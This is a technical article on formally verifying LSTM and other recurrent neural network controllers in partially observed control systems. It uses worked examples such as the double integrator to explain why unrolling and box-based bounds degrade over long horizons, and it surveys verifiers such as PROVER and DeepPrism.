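# Verifying LSTM controllers in partially observable systems: why unrolling fails over long horizons, and the control-theoretic alternatives

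## Why a controller needs memory, and what there is to prove

A controller turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. A thermostat does this for a heated room, and an autopilot does it for an aircraft. Control engineers call the physical system the plant. The plant's state is the list of numbers that, together with the commands, determines what happens next. For a robot arm, these might be the positions and velocities of its joints. Sensors usually report only some of these numbers, which makes the plant partially observable. According to *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021), most real control systems are partially observable because of inaccurate models, limited sensors and physical constraints.

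A controller that keeps some record of earlier measurements can often use them to infer what it cannot measure. In machine learning, a common way to keep such a record is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a set of stored numbers from one time step to the next. Verifying an LSTM controller means proving that the plant and the network, connected together, behave as required from every starting state in some set. Simulation can test only one starting state at a time and must stop after finitely many steps.

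### One remembered number

The double integrator is about the smallest plant that shows the need for memory. It describes a mass sliding on a line without friction:

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + x_2, \qquad x_2^+ = x_2 + u.$$

Here $x_1$ is the position, $x_2$ the velocity and $u$ the commanded push. The superscript $+$ marks the value one time step later. The task is to bring the mass to rest at zero using a sensor that measures only $x_1$.

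The obvious controller, a push proportional to the measurement, $u = Kx_1$, fails for every $K$ because it responds to displacement but not to speed. Under this controller, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ evolves by the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(K, 1)$, whose eigenvalues are $1 \pm \sqrt{K}$. A linear system in discrete time settles at zero from every start exactly when all its eigenvalues have modulus below one. For positive $K$, the eigenvalue $1+\sqrt{K}$ is above one. For negative $K$, the eigenvalues are complex with modulus $\sqrt{1+|K|}$, which is also above one, and the mass swings back and forth ever more widely. For $K=0$, both eigenvalues equal one, and the mass drifts at its initial velocity.

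Now let the controller store one number, the previous measurement $m$:

$$u = -0.1\,x_1 - 0.4\,(x_1 - m), \qquad m^+ = x_1.$$

The difference $x_1 - m$ is the distance covered in the last step, which is the velocity one step ago, so the second term acts as a brake. Each step multiplies $(x_1, x_2, m)$ by a matrix with characteristic polynomial $\lambda^3 - 2\lambda^2 + 1.5\lambda - 0.4$. Its roots are about $0.62$ and $0.69 \pm 0.41i$. The largest modulus is about $0.80$, which is below 1, so the mass comes to rest at zero from any start.

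The mass's path depends on the initial memory as well as on the mass's own initial state. If the mass starts at rest at $x_1 = 1$ and the memory starts at $m = 0$, the controller reacts as though the mass had just moved a whole unit. It brakes hard, and the mass overshoots the origin to $-0.75$ before turning back. If the memory instead starts at $m = 1$, the true previous position of a mass at rest there, the overshoot is only about $0.12$.

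This plant doesn't need a neural network. Control theory has long had controllers with internal state, called dynamic compensators. Gu and colleagues note that for linear plants with suitable objectives, engineers can compute the best linear compensator directly. They use recurrent networks because their objectives may be unknown or awkward in form and their plants may be nonlinear or uncertain. The double integrator is still a useful test. Shen (2020), in *Convex Optimization and Machine Learning for Scalable Verification and Control*, trained a recurrent network with ten memory cells to control it from the position alone. Shen used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error against a numerical score. The score was the size of the measured position at the last step of a run, so it placed no condition on what happens after that step.

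### How recurrent networks came into control

*The act of remembering* (2020) describes how early researchers in reinforcement learning under partial observability looked for memoryless policies ("policy" is the field's term for a controller). A simple improvement is to feed the network a fixed window of recent measurements. The number $m$ above provides such a window, with one past measurement in it.

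A controller that uses a finite window of past observations loses any information older than the window. In *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (2001), Bakker designed a task to expose this limit. A cart has to keep a pole upright without measuring any velocity. In some episodes the "push left" and "push right" commands are swapped, and the network can observe which mode it is in only during the first second. It must remember the mode for as long as it balances the pole, so no finite window is enough to balance it indefinitely. The LSTM learned to do so in both modes in two of ten training runs, and in the other eight it managed hundreds or thousands of steps. An older kind of recurrent network never got beyond the first 50 steps, when the mode was still observable.

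Bakker's network estimated how good each action was. Wierstra, Förster and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent policy gradients*, made the LSTM the policy itself. It balanced a pole without velocity readings for more than 100,000 steps, while earlier methods with a finite set of memory states had reached only about 1,000. Heess, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Memory-based control with recurrent neural networks*, give the cleanest comparison with a memoryless network. They hid the velocities of a cart and pole and changed the pole's length from episode to episode. The LSTM solved the task every time, while the memoryless network failed entirely. Memory also let the LSTM infer the pole's length from how the pole responded, so it was more reliable even than a memoryless network that was given the velocities. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) tested an LSTM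 policy on a small four-legged robot and found that its gait stayed steadier than a memoryless network's as noise increased.

These results are good evidence that LSTMs can control partially observed plants, but "indefinitely" and "100,000 steps" describe simulated runs from particular starting states. Gu and colleagues point out that even one diverging trajectory is unacceptable for an aircraft.

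### The LSTM, gate by gate

An LSTM keeps two vectors, the cell state $c$, which is the memory proper, and the hidden state $h$, which is what the rest of the network gets to see. At each step it receives a measurement $y$ and computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
i &= \sigma(U_i h + W_i y + b_i),\\
f &= \sigma(U_f h + W_f y + b_f),\\
o &= \sigma(U_o h + W_o y + b_o),\\
c^+ &= f \odot c + i \odot \tanh(U_c h + W_c y + b_c),\\
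h^+ &= o \odot \tanh(c^+).
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $U$ and $W$ and the vectors $b$ are weights learned in training. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory the LSTM keeps, the input gate $i$ sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory it outputs.

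The original design of 1997 had no forget gate. Gers and colleagues added one in 2000, after realising that cells with no means of forgetting may grow without limit until the network breaks down. That history is in van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, who asked whether the other two gates are still needed. They removed both and let $1 - f$ do the work of the input gate:

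$$f = \sigma(U_f c + W_f y + b_f), \qquad c^+ = f \odot c + (1-f) \odot \tanh(U_c c + W_c y + b_c), \qquad h^+ = c^+.$$

Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby named the result JANET, for "just another network". Each cell's new value is now a weighted average of its old value and a candidate value, and the gate sets the weights. The gate's typical value determines how long the memory lasts. The usual initialisation puts it at $0.73$, which leaves less than 5% of a stored value after ten steps of zero input. By initialising the gate for long sequences, they obtained $0.9987$, which leaves 97% after twenty steps.

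With that initialisation, JANET scored 99% against the standard LSTM's 98.5% on recognising handwritten digits fed in one pixel at a time, and 92.5% against 91% when the pixels were shuffled. These are classification tasks, so the results support JANET's use in control only indirectly. Shen chose JANET for this performance and because it might take less computation to train and verify. Verification should take less computation because JANET has two sets of weights instead of four and one memory vector instead of two.

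Shen also rewrote the update so that only one kind of nonlinear function appears in it. The logistic function is a shifted and rescaled hyperbolic tangent, $\sigma(z) = \tfrac12\,(1 + \tanh(z/2))$. Write $\tau_f$ for the vector $\tanh(z/2)$, where $z$ is the input to the forget gate, and $\tau_c$ for the $\tanh$ of the candidate. Then $f = \tfrac12(1+\tau_f)$ and $1 - f = \tfrac12(1 - \tau_f)$, and substituting these gives

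$$c^+ = \tfrac12\left(c + c \odot \tau_f + \tau_c - \tau_f \odot \tau_c\right).$$

Training can absorb the factor of one half inside $\tau_f$ into the weights. Apart from the two $\tanh$ terms, the formula uses only sums and products, and several methods for proving properties of LSTM controllers depend on this structure.

### Plant and memory as one system

Let the plant be $x^+ = p(x, u)$ with measurement $y = g(x)$, and let the network be $c^+ = r(c, y)$ with command $u = \ell(c)$. Substituting each into the other removes $u$ and $y$ and leaves a single system whose state is the plant's state stacked on the controller's memory:

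$$s = \begin{bmatrix} x \\ c \end{bmatrix}, \qquad s^+ = \begin{bmatrix} p(x, \ell(c)) \\ r(c, g(x)) \end{bmatrix}.$$

This $s$ is the closed-loop state. For the double integrator with one remembered number, it is $(x_1, x_2, m)$, although the command there also depends directly on the measurement. With Shen's ten cells, $s$ has twelve entries. A full LSTM would also need $h$ in the state, for a total of twenty-two entries.

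The controller receives only $y$, but whoever writes the proof has a model of the plant and can reason about all of $s$. Partial observability is therefore no longer a separate difficulty once the loop is closed, and the proof concerns an ordinary dynamical system that is strongly nonlinear and has rather high dimension. The proof must treat $x$ and $c$ jointly, because the memory depends on what the plant has done, and many combinations of the two never occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that methods may give misleading answers if they ignore which memory contents a real history can produce.

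Complexity theory gives some support for training a controller first and verifying it afterwards. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) summarize the results for partially observable decision problems with finitely many states. No algorithm can compute an optimal policy for an unlimited horizon in general, and finding even the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. But checking a given finite-memory policy against a specification takes only polynomial time. An LSTM has real-valued memory and usually controls a plant with real-valued states, so the polynomial-time result does not directly apply.

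### Four claims one might want proved

**Safety for $T$ steps** means that no trajectory from a given starting set enters a forbidden region within $T$ steps. To check this, we can use the reachable set after $k$ steps, which contains exactly the closed-loop states that some starting state leads to in $k$ steps. For example, if the double integrator with one remembered number starts at rest with $m = 0$ and $x_1$ anywhere between −1 and 1, its reachable positions after five steps run from −0.75 to 0.75, and they stay within the original interval at every earlier step. The exact set seldom has such a simple shape when the loop contains a neural network, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, which contains every reachable state and possibly some others. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) is recent work on this problem. The goal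 of backward analysis is to find which states can lead to a given set.

A proof that a system is safe for $T$ steps does not show that it is safe at step $T+1$. For example, if the double integrator starts with $x_1$ between −1 and 1 and a speed of at most 0.1, and runs without control, its position stays within $\pm 2$ for ten steps but can leave that range at the eleventh. A proof for all time needs a set that contains the starting states, avoids the forbidden region, and that the system cannot leave in one step. JANET's design guarantees such a set for its memory, but not for the plant's state. Each new cell value is a weighted average of the old value and a number between −1 and 1, so cells that start in that interval stay in it.

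The standard tool for proving convergence from a region is a Lyapunov function, a function $V$ of the closed-loop state with $V(0) = 0$, $V(s) > 0$ everywhere else, and $V(s^+) < V(s)$ whenever $s \neq 0$. It acts like an energy that decreases at every step, and it lets us prove convergence without computing trajectories. For the one-dimensional system $x^+ = (x + \tanh x)/3$, which Shen uses as a teaching example, $V = x^2$ works. Since $\tanh x$ lies between 0 and $x$, each step reduces $|x|$ to at most two thirds of its previous value, and $V$ to at most four ninths.

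Finding $V$ can be harder than that. For the double integrator with one remembered number, the squared length of $s$ does not work, because from $(1, 0, 0)$ the next state is $(1, -0.5, 1)$ and the squared length rises from 1 to 2.25. The sum of the squared lengths of the current state and all future states works, because each step removes one positive term. For a linear system, this sum is a quadratic function of $s$, and convex optimisation can find a quadratic $V$ whenever the system is stable.

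Nonlinear systems often converge from only some starting states, and the set of those states is called the region of attraction. For $x^+ = x^3$ it is the open interval from −1 to 1, since a trajectory that starts at 1 stays there and one that starts above 1 diverges. A Lyapunov function can certify part of such a region. If $V$ decreases at every nonzero state where $V \le \rho$, a trajectory that starts in that set cannot leave it and must converge. In the example, $V = x^2$ satisfies this condition for every $\rho$ below 1. In a loop with memory, the region is a set of values of $s$, and because designers normally start the memory at zero, the slice with $c = 0$ matters most in practice. Gu and colleagues prove exponential stability, a stronger property that keeps the distance from the target below a constant times $\rho^k$ after $k$ steps. Their $\rho$ is a decay rate, unrelated to the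 level of $V$.

Neither convergence nor safety implies the other. The mass that starts at $x_1 = 1$ with $m = 0$ converges, but it would hit a wall placed at $-0.5$ on the way. A system can also circle inside a safe set forever without converging.

**Robustness to input noise.** The usual version for recurrent networks bounds how far the output can move when the inputs change slightly over a fixed number of steps, and most existing methods for verifying recurrent networks target this claim, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A version with no fixed horizon is incremental input-to-state stability. It compares two copies of a system with different initial states and different inputs, and requires that at every time $t$

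$$\|s_1(t) - s_2(t)\| \le \beta\big(\|s_1(0) - s_2(0)\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\big(\text{largest input difference so far}\big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as $t$ grows and $\gamma$ is zero when the inputs agree. For the one-cell memory $c^+ = 0.5c + y$ the right-hand side is $0.5^t$ times the initial difference plus twice the largest input difference. The network forgets how it started, and it also recovers from a burst of bad readings. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, use the property for the second purpose, to bound how long an LSTM takes to return to normal after anomalous inputs. It is a property of the network alone, though. Once the plant closes the loop, a disturbed command changes later measurements, and the two copies no longer receive the same inputs.

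### Gates that most verifiers could not read

When Shen wrote in 2020, most tools for verifying neural networks assumed the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Once a solver fixes which case holds for every unit, the network is linear, so the solver can in principle work through all the cases exactly. This doesn't work for an LSTM, because no finite set of linear cases reproduces the $\tanh$ and logistic functions it uses. LSTM gates add a further difficulty because they multiply two varying quantities, as in $c \odot \tau_f$, whereas a standard ReLU network only takes weighted sums of its activations.

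Building the recurrent network from ReLUs would avoid the mismatch, but practitioners rarely do this. Shen attributes their choice to training, because the gentler slopes of the sigmoid family help keep the training signal from vanishing or exploding over long sequences. A verifier for LSTM controllers therefore has to handle sigmoids, products and the loop. It can either unroll the loop into a long feedforward network or treat it directly as a dynamical system.

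## The case for unrolling the network

For any fixed number of steps, a recurrent network computes the same function as a feedforward network with one copy of the recurrent network per step. The copies share the same weights, and each passes its memory to the next. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) notes that the training algorithm commonly unrolls the network this way to compute its gradients.

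A proof about the unrolled network is therefore a proof about the original, so anyone with a good verifier for feedforward networks can use it on recurrent ones. Such verifiers have had years of development. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended it to the multiplications inside an LSTM.

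Unrolling can also show how a controller fails. If some trajectory violates the requirement, an exact solver returns one, with its starting state and commands. An engineer can then replay it in simulation and retrain the controller. A failed search for a Lyapunov function, or for an inductive invariant (a set the system never leaves), doesn't show whether the controller is bad or the search was too weak.

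Many requirements have a deadline. A gripper may have two seconds to close on a part, and a spoken command has an end. Shen's network for the double integrator was likewise scored only on the last step of a run. A claim about that step may be true even if the loop is unstable afterwards, in which case convergence cannot be proved. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rival method but describes unrolling as effective, though with computation that grows exponentially with the horizon.

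### One copy per step

Take a memory that consists of one ReLU cell, $h^+ = \max(0,\ 0.5h + y)$, and starts at zero. After three measurements it holds

$$h_3 = \max\big(0,\ 0.5\max(0,\ 0.5\max(0,\ y_1) + y_2) + y_3\big),$$

and this formula is already a feedforward network with three layers. The first layer turns the inputs $(y_1, y_2, y_3)$ into $(h_1, y_2, y_3)$, the second turns those into $(h_2, y_3)$, and the third produces $h_3$. If the measurements are $1$, $-0.2$ and $0.1$, the cell holds $1$, then $0.3$, then $0.25$, and the three layers compute the same numbers.

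Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, gave the construction for recurrent ReLU networks of any width. Their network starts with zero memory, updates it by $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{ih}y_t)$ and computes its output from the last $h_t$. They proved that the unrolled network gives the same output as the original for every input sequence of the chosen length.

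They arranged the layers in two ways. In "input on demand", the arrangement in the example above, the layers carry each measurement forward unchanged until its step. In "input on start", the first layer multiplies all the measurements by $W_{ih}$ at once, and later layers carry the products forward instead. This choice affects the layers' size, because each product has as many entries as the memory. With 16 memory units, two measured numbers and eight steps, the first layer has 128 outputs under input on start but only 30 under input on demand. In both arrangements, the units that carry values forward must be linear, since a ReLU would replace a negative value with zero. A pair of ReLUs can replace each linear unit, because $z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z)$.

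### A controller in a loop

In a control loop the measurements are not free inputs, because each one depends on the commands before it. Akintunde and colleagues handle this by writing the whole loop as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. A ReLU fits into such a program exactly. In the standard encoding, if $z$ lies between known bounds $l < 0 < u$, then $v = \max(0, z)$ holds precisely when some $\delta \in \{0, 1\}$ satisfies

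$$v \ge 0, \qquad v \ge z, \qquad v \le u\,\delta, \qquad v \le z - l\,(1-\delta).$$

Setting $\delta = 1$ forces $v = z$, and setting $\delta = 0$ forces $v = 0$. The plant has to be piecewise linear too, or the user has to approximate it by something that is. To check the requirement "after $k$ steps, condition $C$ holds", the procedure then works as follows:

1. Constrain the first state $x_0$ to the starting set.
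2. For each step, add constraints that link the measurement to the state, the command to all measurements so far (through an unrolled copy of the right length), and the next state to the current state and command.
3. Add the negation of $C$ at $x_k$, and ask a solver for values that satisfy all the constraints together.

If no such values exist, every trajectory meets the requirement. If the solver finds some, they describe a trajectory that violates it. Akintunde and colleagues proved that the procedure gives the right answer in both cases.

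They also allow requirements of the form "$C_2$ holds within $k$ steps, and $C_1$ holds until then", such as reaching a goal by a deadline without hitting anything on the way. For these, the procedure moves forward one step at a time and keeps only the trajectories that have not yet reached $C_2$. Once none are left, the requirement is proved. A trajectory that breaks $C_1$ first, or still hasn't reached $C_2$ after $k$ steps, is a counterexample.

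Akintunde and colleagues used a simulated pendulum that the controller had to keep upright by pushing left or right with a fixed force. The controller was a recurrent network with 16 ReLU units, trained by reinforcement learning. The pendulum started between upright and $\pi/64$ to the right, with an angular velocity between 0 and 0.3, and after $n$ steps it had to lean no more than $\varepsilon$ to the left. They checked every $n$ from 1 to 8 for four values of $\varepsilon$. For $n = 3$ and $\varepsilon = \pi/70$ (about 0.045), the solver found a violation. Starting exactly upright and at rest, the network pushed left at all three steps, and the pendulum ended at an angle of $-0.046$, still falling. A test that only averaged the score over many runs could easily have missed this.

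Under input on demand, all the eight-step checks finished within 0.71 seconds on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. Under input on start, they took between 240 and 693 seconds. The constraint system for eight steps had 4,970 variables under input on demand and 11,130 under input on start. Some of these variables are avoidable, because the encoding adds a complete new unrolling at every step when it could reuse the memory variables from the step before.

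The test is weaker evidence for partially observed control than the definitions suggest. The definitions allow a controller that measures only part of the state, but the one tested received both the angle and the angular velocity. The solver also analyzed a ReLU network that approximates the pendulum, so a proof would apply to the pendulum itself only with a bound on the approximation error.

A more recent test reached a similar horizon without building the unrolled network. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* models two carts connected by springs and dampers with a recurrent ReLU network of 4 memory units, and their controller with another of 8. The method computes the exact reachable sets up to the fifth time step, which is less than half a second of motion. It also computes every starting state that leads into a chosen unsafe region at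 that step, which gives the full set of counterexamples rather than the single one a solver returns.

### Bounds for sigmoids and for products

Neither method is exact for an LSTM, whose gates are not piecewise linear. The unrolling itself still loses nothing, but the verifier now has to over-approximate each nonlinear function with linear bounds. Between 0 and 1, for example,

$$0.76\,z \;\le\; \tanh z \;\le\; 0.79\,z + 0.07,$$

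and the two lines are never more than 0.1 apart. The lower line follows the chord between the endpoints, and the upper line follows the tangent at the midpoint. The logistic function allows bounds of the same kind. The gap is usually larger when the range of $z$ includes zero, where both curves change from bending upwards to bending downwards.

Once every nonlinear function has such bounds, the verifier can work backwards from the requirement. To prove that an output is positive, for example, it writes the output as a linear expression in the units of the last layer. It then replaces each unit that has a positive coefficient by its lower bound and each unit that has a negative coefficient by its upper bound. This gives an expression in the units one layer earlier that is never greater than the output. The verifier repeats this through all the copies of the network until only the inputs remain.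 The minimum of a linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to compute, and if it is positive, the requirement holds.

Each product in an LSTM's update is a function of two variables, $x$ and $y$, so the verifier encloses its curved surface between two flat planes rather than lines. The products come in two kinds, $\sigma(x)\,y$ at the forget gate and $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ at the input and output gates. JANET needs only the same two, because $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$.

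Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a verifier called PROVER on this idea. To find a lower plane $Ax + By + C$ over a rectangle of possible $x$ and $y$, PROVER samples 100 points in the rectangle. A linear program then picks the plane that is as close as possible to the surface at those points without going above it at any of them. Since the plane may still cut through the surface between the samples, PROVER computes the largest violation and lowers the plane by that amount. For $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, the largest violation can only be at a corner, at a stationary point on an edge, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives of the gap are zero. With $s = \sigma(x)$, the interior points satisfy

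$$s^4 - (2+B)s^3 + (1+2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0,$$

so PROVER only has to evaluate the gap at a handful of points. For $\sigma(x)\,y$ it can skip the interior altogether, because the gap has no minimum there.

One plane from their worked example is $0.04x + 0.46y + 0.01$. It lies below $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ wherever $x$ is between 0.4 and 1.6 and $y$ is between 0.23 and 0.77. We can check this by hand at the four corners:

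| $x$ | $y$ | $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ | Plane | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.1353 | 0.1318 | 0.0035 |
| 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.1881 | 0.1798 | 0.0083 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.3873 | 0.3802 | 0.0071 |
| 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.5383 | 0.4282 | 0.1101 |

Checking the corners is enough here because, for positive $x$ and $y$, the surface bends downwards along each axis, so the gap between it and the plane is smallest at a corner. A verifier that tracked only ranges would have to use the constant lower bound 0.1353 everywhere. The plane rises with $x$ and $y$, so it keeps some of the relation between a gate's inputs and its output, and backward substitution depends on that relation.

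### Tighter planes and finer splits

The plane closest to the surface is not always the best one for the final proof. Ryou and colleagues illustrate this by trying to prove that one output of a single LSTM cell exceeds another for every input between −1.2 and 1.2. The true difference never falls below about 0.10, but the closest planes give a lower bound of only −0.11. PROVER therefore computes five candidate planes for each bound, one from samples of the whole rectangle and four from samples of triangles within it. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so PROVER can adjust the weights by gradient descent to raise the final bound. In the example, this raises the bound to 0.01, which proves that the first output is always larger.

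PROVER certifies an image by proving that its classification stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 0.01. On MNIST's handwritten digits, cut into four strips that the LSTM reads in turn, the adjustment made little difference for one layer of 32 units. With three layers, it raised the share of images that PROVER could certify from 65% to 95%. With seven strips and one layer, PROVER certified 63%. When only the first of the seven strips varied, PROVER took 348 seconds per image with adjusted weights and 65 seconds without, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN, a verifier from 2019.

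Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers. Their spoken-digit classifier had two LSTM layers of 32 units and processed about 15 time steps per recording. The version of PROVER without adjusted weights certified 70% of recordings against noise whose peak is one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak. For a classifier of 35 spoken words, with two layers of 50 units, PROVER certified only 46%, even with adjusted weights and noise ten times weaker. Their largest network had four layers of 256 units and recognised human activities from up to six seconds of motion-sensor data.

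*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses the upper and lower planes together, whereas PROVER chooses them separately. The two planes and the sides of the rectangle enclose the surface in a truncated prism, a box with a slanted top and bottom. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. Many pairs of planes give the same volume, so the paper's verifier, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of that distance and the tilt of the planes, with weights of 0.674 and 0.326 found by search.

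DeepPrism, using one plane above each surface and one below, certified more MNIST images than PROVER on every network tested. The table gives the percentage certified when each pixel value can change by up to 0.012.

| Strips | Units per layer | Layers | PROVER (%) | DeepPrism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
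| 4 | 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

The advantage was much smaller on speech, where DeepPrism certified 72% of spoken digits and PROVER 70% at the noise level described above. On film reviews it ranged from 1 to 11 percentage points, depending on the size of the perturbation. The comparison also leaves out PROVER's adjusted weights. Lin and colleagues report that when both verifiers combine several planes, the choice of planes has no significant effect, because gradient descent makes up most of the difference. Using more candidate planes helped more. For two layers of 32 units and a pixel change of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72% of images when it divided each rectangle into four triangles and 96% when it used sixteen smaller rectangles instead, though the time per image rose from 17 to 39 seconds.

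A verifier can also split the problem into smaller ones. If the input to a $\tanh$ lies between −1 and 1, the verifier can treat the negative and positive halves separately, with much tighter bounds on each, and the requirement holds if it is proved for both. Shi and colleagues do this for any nonlinear function, including products, using good split points that they compute in advance and store in a table. In an LSTM, splitting the range of a memory cell can tighten the bounds on two operations, because the cell feeds both a multiplication by the forget gate and a $\tanh$. But each further split can double the number of problems, so the verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

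In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) choose which units to split by estimating how much each unit at each time step contributes to the final output. Their verifier keeps the five highest-scoring units whose input range includes zero and splits the earliest first, because a tighter bound at an early step improves all the later ones. To measure the benefit, they took 50 inputs per network, increased the perturbation until the verifier failed without splitting, and counted how often it succeeded with splitting at that same perturbation.

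Most of the networks were plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 units. Splitting made 24 to 35 failed proofs per network succeed for images presented as sequences of 8 steps, and 1 to 16 for pen strokes of 45 steps. The experiments also included LSTMs with 4 to 32 units on MNIST. The best LSTM result was 38 of 49 failed proofs, with 8 units and two steps. With seven steps, the number fell to between 8 and 15 out of 50. These numbers measure the benefit of splitting near the limit of what the verifier could already prove, so they are not comparable with the percentages for PROVER and DeepPrism.

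PROVER, DeepPrism, and Lin and Hong's verifier were all tested on standalone classifiers, where each part of the input varies independently within its own small range. In a control loop, only the starting state varies freely, and it determines each measurement through the plant and the earlier commands. In principle, the backward substitution can continue through the plant's equations until only the starting state remains. The double integrator's equations are linear, so substituting through them adds no error, and all the looseness in the final bound comes from the gates.

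## Why cost and error grow with the number of steps

Shen argued that a proof by unrolling cannot cover many steps, because the verifier has to process them in order. A feedforward classifier needs one proof per region of inputs. In an unrolled network, the verifier has to pass a set of possible memory contents from each step to the next, so the proof for step 20 starts from the bounds for step 19. Each step adds computing time, and the looseness of the bounds compounds because each step over-approximates the image of a set that was already too large. After enough steps, the proof succeeds only for a tiny set of starting states.

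The argument assumes a verifier that works step by step and keeps only a simple set between steps. The part about error depends heavily on this assumption, while the part about cost depends on it much less.

### Counting units and cases

Unrolling a network with $n$ memory units over $t$ steps adds $(t-1)\cdot n$ units (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020, *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*). A plain recurrent network with 128 units gains 127,872 units over 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds of control at 50 commands a second. An LSTM of the same size takes more computation to verify because each unit evaluates five nonlinear functions per step (the three gates, the candidate value and the $\tanh$ at the output). Over 1,000 steps, the verifier must handle $128 \times 5 \times 1{,}000 = 640{,}000$ nonlinear evaluations, along with 384,000 products. JANET needs only two nonlinear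 functions per unit, but that still makes 256,000 evaluations.

The running time of a verifier that uses linear bounds grows faster than these counts. To bound a gate at step $k$, the verifier substitutes backwards through $k$ copies of the network. Over $T$ steps, this takes $1 + 2 + \dots + T = T(T+1)/2$ passes through a copy, or 500,500 for 1,000 steps. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the work, which makes long horizons slow to verify but not necessarily infeasible.

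Exact solvers can scale much worse, with running time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative has two cases, so $N$ such units have $2^N$ combinations. Verifying feedforward ReLU networks is NP-complete, and a solver that splits cases can take time exponential in $N$, which tends to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Solvers usually need to check far fewer combinations than the worst case, though. Akintunde and colleagues' pendulum controller had 16 memory units, so eight steps involve 128 ReLUs and up to $3 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. Their solver still finished within a second, because it can rule out many combinations at once by solving one linear program. Jacoby and colleagues tested the same group's tool over a longer horizon, on a small speaker-recognition network with one hidden layer. The task was to prove that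 the second-ranked speaker could not overtake the first when the input changed by at most 0.01. At 180 steps, the tool had not finished after 24 hours. Jacoby and colleagues' own method, which replaces unrolling with an inductive invariant, took 2.5 seconds. This result shows that unrolling can become impractical over long horizons, but one query on one network can't establish how many steps are too many for other controllers.

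### A box that outgrows the system

The error can ruin a proof much sooner, even without any neural network. Take the double integrator with one remembered number. Its closed-loop state $(x_1, x_2, m)$ evolves by the matrix

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0.4 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Suppose the verifier stores a box, meaning a separate range for each of the three numbers. If the box is centred at zero and $r$ lists the half-widths of its sides, the next box has half-widths $|A|\,r$, where $|A|$ is $A$ with each entry replaced by its absolute value. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) proves that, for a single step, this is the smallest box that contains every successor of the points in the current box.

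Start the mass at rest with $m = 0$ and $x_1$ anywhere between −1 and 1. The position's half-width then develops as follows:

| Step | True half-width | Half-width of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 216 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 99,318 |

The error begins at the second step. After one step, a mass at position 1 is always moving left at 0.5, because the controller has just pushed it left. The box cannot represent this link between position and velocity, so it also contains a mass at position 1 moving right at 0.5. No trajectory produces this state, but in the analysis that mass reaches 1.5 one step later.

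In the long run, the true state shrinks by a factor of about 0.80 per step, the largest modulus among the eigenvalues of $A$, while the box grows by a factor of about 1.85, the largest among those of $|A|$. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) studies this situation, in which the true states converge but the computed ranges diverge. The "wrapping effect" is named for wrapping a set in a simpler shape at every step. A standard illustration from Moore, also used in *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), is a square that rotates without changing size. If the box around it is turned by an eighth of a turn and then enclosed in a new upright box, the width grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. After eight such steps, or one full turn, the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

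The table also illustrates Shen's vanishing starting set. The mass stays between −1 and 1 from every starting position in that range, but a verifier using boxes can prove this for 20 steps only if the mass starts within 0.00001 of zero.

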